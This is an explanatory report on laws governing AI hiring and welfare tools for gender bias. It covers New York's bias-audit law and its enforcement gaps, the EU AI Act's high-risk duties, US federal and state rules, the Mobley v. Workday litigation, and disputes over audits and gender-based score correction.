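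Many tools give applicants a score instead of a yes or no. For these tools, the city's rules compare the shares of women and men who score above the median for all applicants, regardless of the employer's own cut-off. Suppose men average 50 points and women 48, and both sets of scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. About 46% of women and 54% of men then score above the median, a ratio of 0.85. If the employer interviews only the top 5% of applicants, it will interview about 4% of the women and 6% of the men, a ratio of 0.66. The published ratio would be above four-fifths even though the ratio for the employer's actual selections was well below it.

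*Null Compliance* (2024), a study of the law, calls the audits "disparate impact audits" because they measure only that kind of bias, and only by race and gender, not age, disability or pregnancy. The audits don't report error rates or test whether people with high scores do the job better. Auditors also don't have to check whether changing the name on an application changes its score, so a tool could add points for women's names, deduct points for career breaks and end up with a ratio of one. City guidance appears to let auditors pool data from different jobs, and pooling hid gaps in the pymetrics records. The law doesn't cover software that decides who sees a job advertisement.

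Employers can also avoid the audit. Fisher Phillips' *New York Lawmakers Aim to Close Loopholes* explains that the law applies only when the tool plays a predominant role in the decision, so an employer can say that its managers play that role and no audit is required. This test is weak because people in the experiment on biased recommendations had the final say and still mostly followed the program.

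### Few audits, and mostly good ones

Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes a search of 267 employers that found 14 audit reports and 12 notices to applicants. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because some may not have used a tool it covers. An outsider cannot tell whether a missing document is a violation, and *Null Compliance* takes its title from this situation. Gutierrez and Metaxa (2025) collected every audit they could find citywide up to early November 2024, 116 in total, and describe great difficulty in finding them and extracting the figures.

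Most of the audits found in the search of 267 employers showed ratios above the four-fifths threshold. Consumer Reports notes that forthcoming research suggested many hiring tools fall below it, and the researchers inferred that employers tend to post good results and withhold bad ones. An employer that posts a bad audit gives rejected applicants evidence for a lawsuit, while one that posts nothing risks a fine only if the city notices. The published ratios are therefore a poor guide to hiring tools in general.

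The city rarely detected violations of Local Law 144. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance where the city's own review had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The auditors called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the city handled complaints, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's statement, republished by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), adds that the city had most trouble spotting violations when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted a bias audit. Applicants can't report these employers, because they don't know that a program scored them.

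The city agency promised to adopt most of the recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also requires a study of how such tools affect employees, but it adds no duty for employers.

### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, covers welfare as well as hiring, and it regulates developers as well as users. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the Act with this year's amendments. The Act's main duties apply to a list of "high-risk" uses, which includes recruitment software that targets job advertisements, filters applications or evaluates candidates. The list also includes software that public authorities use to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim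 them. According to the preamble, hiring tools can affect people's livelihoods and perpetuate old patterns of discrimination, for example against women, and people who depend on benefits are vulnerable in relation to the authority that pays them.

It is less clear whether the list covers a score that only selects people for investigation. A city like Rotterdam could argue that its staff, not its model, evaluated eligibility. A recipient could answer that the city used the model to find benefits to reduce or reclaim. Programs that only carry out rules written by people fall outside the Act's definition of AI, so an agency could keep a crude hand-built scorecard without meeting any of these duties.

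The Act calls the developer the "provider" and the organisation using the system the "deployer". A provider must examine its data for biases that could lead to discrimination and take steps to reduce them. It must also document the system, make human oversight possible, and check that the system meets the Act's requirements before selling it. For hiring and benefits systems, the provider does this check itself.

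A deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent staff to oversee the system, keep its logs and tell people when it helps make decisions about them. A public authority must also assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before using it, according to the commentary *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*. Private employers generally don't have to make this assessment. Nobody has to publish an impact ratio, so a rejected applicant would learn less about how the system treats women and men as groups than she would from a New York audit. She could still ask the employer to explain the system's role in her own case.

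None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them days before the deadline. According to the National Law Review, the new date for hiring and the other listed uses is 2 December 2027. Older systems may have longer, because the Act as passed in 2024 exempted systems already on the market unless their design changed significantly, and gave public authorities until August 2030 to make theirs comply.

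Until then, people in the EU have to rely on older equality and data protection laws. Those laws were enough for the Dutch and French rulings on Meta, and the Austrian jobseeker case was decided under data protection law. But they mostly help only after someone has found evidence of harm.

### Using sensitive data to test for bias

The same amending regulation added *Article 4a* to the EU Artificial Intelligence Act, which applies now. It allows providers of high-risk systems to "exceptionally" process special categories of personal data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, but requires safeguards for the people concerned. The 2024 Act already contained a similar permission, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the amendments extend it.

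The rule matters less for gender because European data protection law does not treat gender as "special category" data, a status it gives to facts such as ethnic origin, health and sexual orientation. An employer that wants to compare women's and men's selection rates can already record gender under the ordinary rules, which require a lawful reason and limit how the employer uses the data. Article 4a helps when a gap affects only some women. For example, a developer may need health data to find out whether a tool marks down pregnant applicants, or data on ethnic origin to check how a model like Rotterdam's scores migrant mothers.

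### The federal retreat in the United States

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 is the main federal law on sex discrimination in employment. It forbids disparate treatment, and since 1991 it has also specified how disparate impact claims work. An applicant must first show that a particular practice, such as a screening program, causes a disparity. The employer must then prove that the practice is job-related and necessary to the business. Even if the employer succeeds, the applicant can win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an equally useful alternative with less impact.

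Congress has not changed that law, but the government has largely stopped enforcing the part on disparate impact. President Trump's April 2025 order, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, told federal agencies to give such enforcement low priority. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which handles complaints under Title VII, then told staff to close pending cases that rested only on disparate impact. The commission had earlier backed the lawsuit against Workday described below but has since deleted its guidance on adverse impact from AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025).

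Applicants can still sue on their own, but a woman who suspects a screening program of bias lacks records of how it treated other applicants, which the EEOC could have demanded. The order does not change enforcement against disparate treatment. An employer whose language model gives higher scores to women's names may therefore face a greater risk of federal enforcement than one whose software rejects people with career breaks.

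### Illinois, California and Colorado

Amendments to the Illinois Human Rights Act that took effect on 1 January 2026 require employers to tell people when they use AI in employment decisions and forbid using it in a way that discriminates (Cunningham and Witt, 2026). They also forbid using postcodes as a proxy for a protected group, but they do not require an audit.

California's civil rights regulations, in force since October 2025, confirm that the state's ban on employment discrimination covers automated systems, and require employers to keep related records for four years. The regulations don't require employers to test for bias, but a court may consider whether they did and how they responded to the results. Separate privacy regulations give many businesses until 1 January 2027 to start notifying applicants before using automated technology for significant decisions.

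Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 that required developers and employers to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination. In 2025 legislators postponed its start from February 2026 to 30 June 2026, and in 2026 they considered a narrower replacement centred on notices to applicants. Trump had criticised the original law in a December 2025 order against state AI laws, arguing that it might force models to give false results to avoid unequal outcomes.

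### The case against Workday

The most closely watched American case, *Mobley v. Workday*, is against a software vendor rather than an employer. Workday sells personnel software to more than 11,500 organisations. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the company in February 2023. He says he has applied for more than 100 jobs since 2017 at companies that use its recruiting tools and has been rejected every time. HR Dive reports that he suspected automation because many rejections came immediately or in the middle of the night. Jill Hughes, Sheilah Johnson-Rocha and FaithLinh Rowe later joined him as plaintiffs.

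A hundred rejections are weaker evidence of discrimination than they sound. Columbus' BIN 1230 (2026), in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate*, cites the plaintiffs' figures for 2024, which show more than 356 million applications through Workday and more than 27 million offers from employers, or roughly one offer for every 13 applications. If every application had the same independent chance, about one in 2,700 people who applied 100 times would be rejected every time. But applicants differ in their qualifications, and people who keep being rejected keep applying, so such runs must be much more common than that.

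The plaintiffs allege that Workday trains its AI on information about employers' existing staff. If it does, the AI would carry the same risk for women as pymetrics' method did. Workday disputes the allegation.

### Why a vendor might be liable

Applicants would normally sue the employer that rejected them, so someone rejected by 100 employers would need 100 lawsuits over what may be a single program. Mobley argued instead that Workday itself falls under the discrimination laws. Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* explains that the court rejected the idea that Workday is an employment agency but accepted that it could be an employer's "agent", because employers had plausibly handed it their traditional job of rejecting and advancing candidates. In an order, the US District Court for the Northern District of California (2025) noted that Workday's website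 had advertised "automatically dispositioning or moving candidates forward".

Judge Rita Lin issued the latest major ruling on 22 June 2026. Workday had argued that California's Fair Employment and Housing Act should not protect people who lived and applied for jobs elsewhere. Lin disagreed because the plaintiffs allege that the company designed and ran its tools from its California headquarters. According to Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, she also held that under California law a vendor can be liable for its own conduct, whether or not its customers are.

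| Claim | Position after the June ruling |
|---|---|
| Sex discrimination, under Title VII and California law | Continues |
| Discrimination against Black applicants, under Title VII and California law | Continues |
| Age discrimination, under federal and California law | Continues |
| Disability discrimination, under federal law | Continues, including Hughes's claim |
| Discrimination against Asian American applicants | Dismissed, because Rowe had no permission to add it |
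| Workday's liability as an employer, for using the tools on its own applicants | Struck out, also for lack of permission |
| Intentional discrimination | Rejected earlier |

The plaintiffs added the sex discrimination claims only in November 2025, and Sellers (2026), in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, confirms that claims covering women remain. At this stage the judge decides only whether the allegations would break the law if proven, not whether they are true. No court has found that Workday's tools discriminated against women or anyone else.

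### Workday's answer

Workday calls the claims false. It told HR Dive that customers "maintain full control of their hiring processes" and that its technology considers only job qualifications, not protected traits. The second point is a defense against a claim of disparate treatment but not one of disparate impact, because the program may still rely on proxies for those traits.

The company also said that it rigorously tests its products for harm to protected groups. The plaintiffs asked for the results, but a magistrate judge denied the request on 29 May 2026. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data* that lawyer-client confidentiality protected the tests because Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the tests to give legal advice. The judge also declined to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant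 data. A company can therefore tell buyers that it tests for bias without showing rejected applicants the results, which is the strongest practical reason for a law that requires someone to publish them.

In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked the court to let them sue on behalf of large groups of applicants, including women. Workday opposed this on 10 November, and Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the company's filings. Workday says the lawsuit concerns three features that two companies built on different data, and that each employer enables and configures them itself. It says the plaintiffs report the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had enabled a challenged feature as from nearly 500 that had not. It also asks the court to break up the group of more than 15,000 people who have joined the age claim, arguing that there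 is no evidence its AI ever scored most of them.

The comparison of employers is good evidence that a rejection alone does not prove automated screening. It does not show that the features treat women and men equally. That would require selection rates by gender at the employers that used them. The hearing is on 9 March 2027.

### The dispute over mandatory audits

Critics of New York City's law want broader duties. They can point out that better auditing methods alone would achieve little, because the employers with the worst results have the most to gain from not publishing them. Fisher Phillips describes proposals in the New York state legislature that would remove the exemption for tools that don't play the predominant role in hiring decisions and let applicants sue employers, developers and vendors. Applicants could then enforce the law when the city did not, but only if they knew that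 an employer had used a tool.

Employers and vendors object to the cost and to the growing number of different rules. Cunningham and Witt describe the "compliance complexity" of the new state and local laws. A company may need an annual ratio to hire in New York, a notice in Chicago and, from December 2027, documents and oversight in Paris. Complying with one law does not protect it under the others.

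Employers also object that an audit can make an unbiased tool look biased by chance. If such a tool advances 15% of applicants and the audit covers 100 women and 100 men, chance alone will push the impact ratio for one gender or the other below 0.8 about half the time. An employer who publishes that figure may face a lawsuit even though its tool is unbiased. The best answer is to keep the audit and report the number of applicants and the statistical uncertainty beside each ratio, as Bommasani and colleagues did in testing for significance. The cost of audits is a harder objection to answer. If audits lead small firms to give up software and return to recruiters who mark women down, the law will harm the people it was meant to protect.

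### Whether correcting for gender is unequal treatment

Others object to the correction itself. Suppose an employer finds that its tool underrates women, so it sets the pass mark at 78 for women and 80 for men. A man who scores 79 is rejected, while a woman who scores 78 passes. He did nothing to cause the tool's bias, and his score may be accurate. Trump's 2025 order makes a broader version of this argument, saying that liability for unequal outcomes pushes employers to balance groups instead of judging individuals. The argument is strongest where the groups differ in the relevant qualifications, because equal selection rates would then require unequal standards.

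Since 1991, Title VII has barred American employers from adjusting employment test scores, or using different cut-offs, on the basis of sex, even to correct a bias. The separate cut-offs that Lipton and colleagues found most accurate would probably be illegal for any score that counts as such a test. The Supreme Court went further in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), a case about race. New Haven had discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates did much better than Black ones. The court held that this was disparate treatment, since the city lacked strong evidence that using the results would have made it liable for disparate impact. But it also said an employer may consider how to make a test fair to everyone before people take it.

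That distinction leaves room for many remedies. A developer can stop a model from penalising the word "women's", replace a biased label or drop a useless question about career breaks. Each of these changes the rule for every applicant, and the developer uses gender only to find the fault. Training many models and picking the one with the smallest gender gap is more contentious, because gender then influences the choice of rule, even though the rule treats everyone alike.

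EU law allows somewhat more. In *Marschall* (1997), the Court of Justice accepted a rule that favoured women over equally qualified men for promotion where women were underrepresented, provided that the employer assessed each candidate individually and could still choose the man for reasons specific to him. In *Kalanke* (1995), it had rejected a rule that gave women automatic priority. Software that breaks every tie in favour of the woman looks much more like the rule in *Kalanke*.

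The objection also applies to the language models that already favour women. If Greg loses an interview that Emily gets with the same application, he has been treated unequally, whether the developer intended it or not. A test that swaps the names would reveal this, but Local Law 144 does not require one. Such a test would be useful both to people who oppose gender-conscious correction and to those who want more protection for women.
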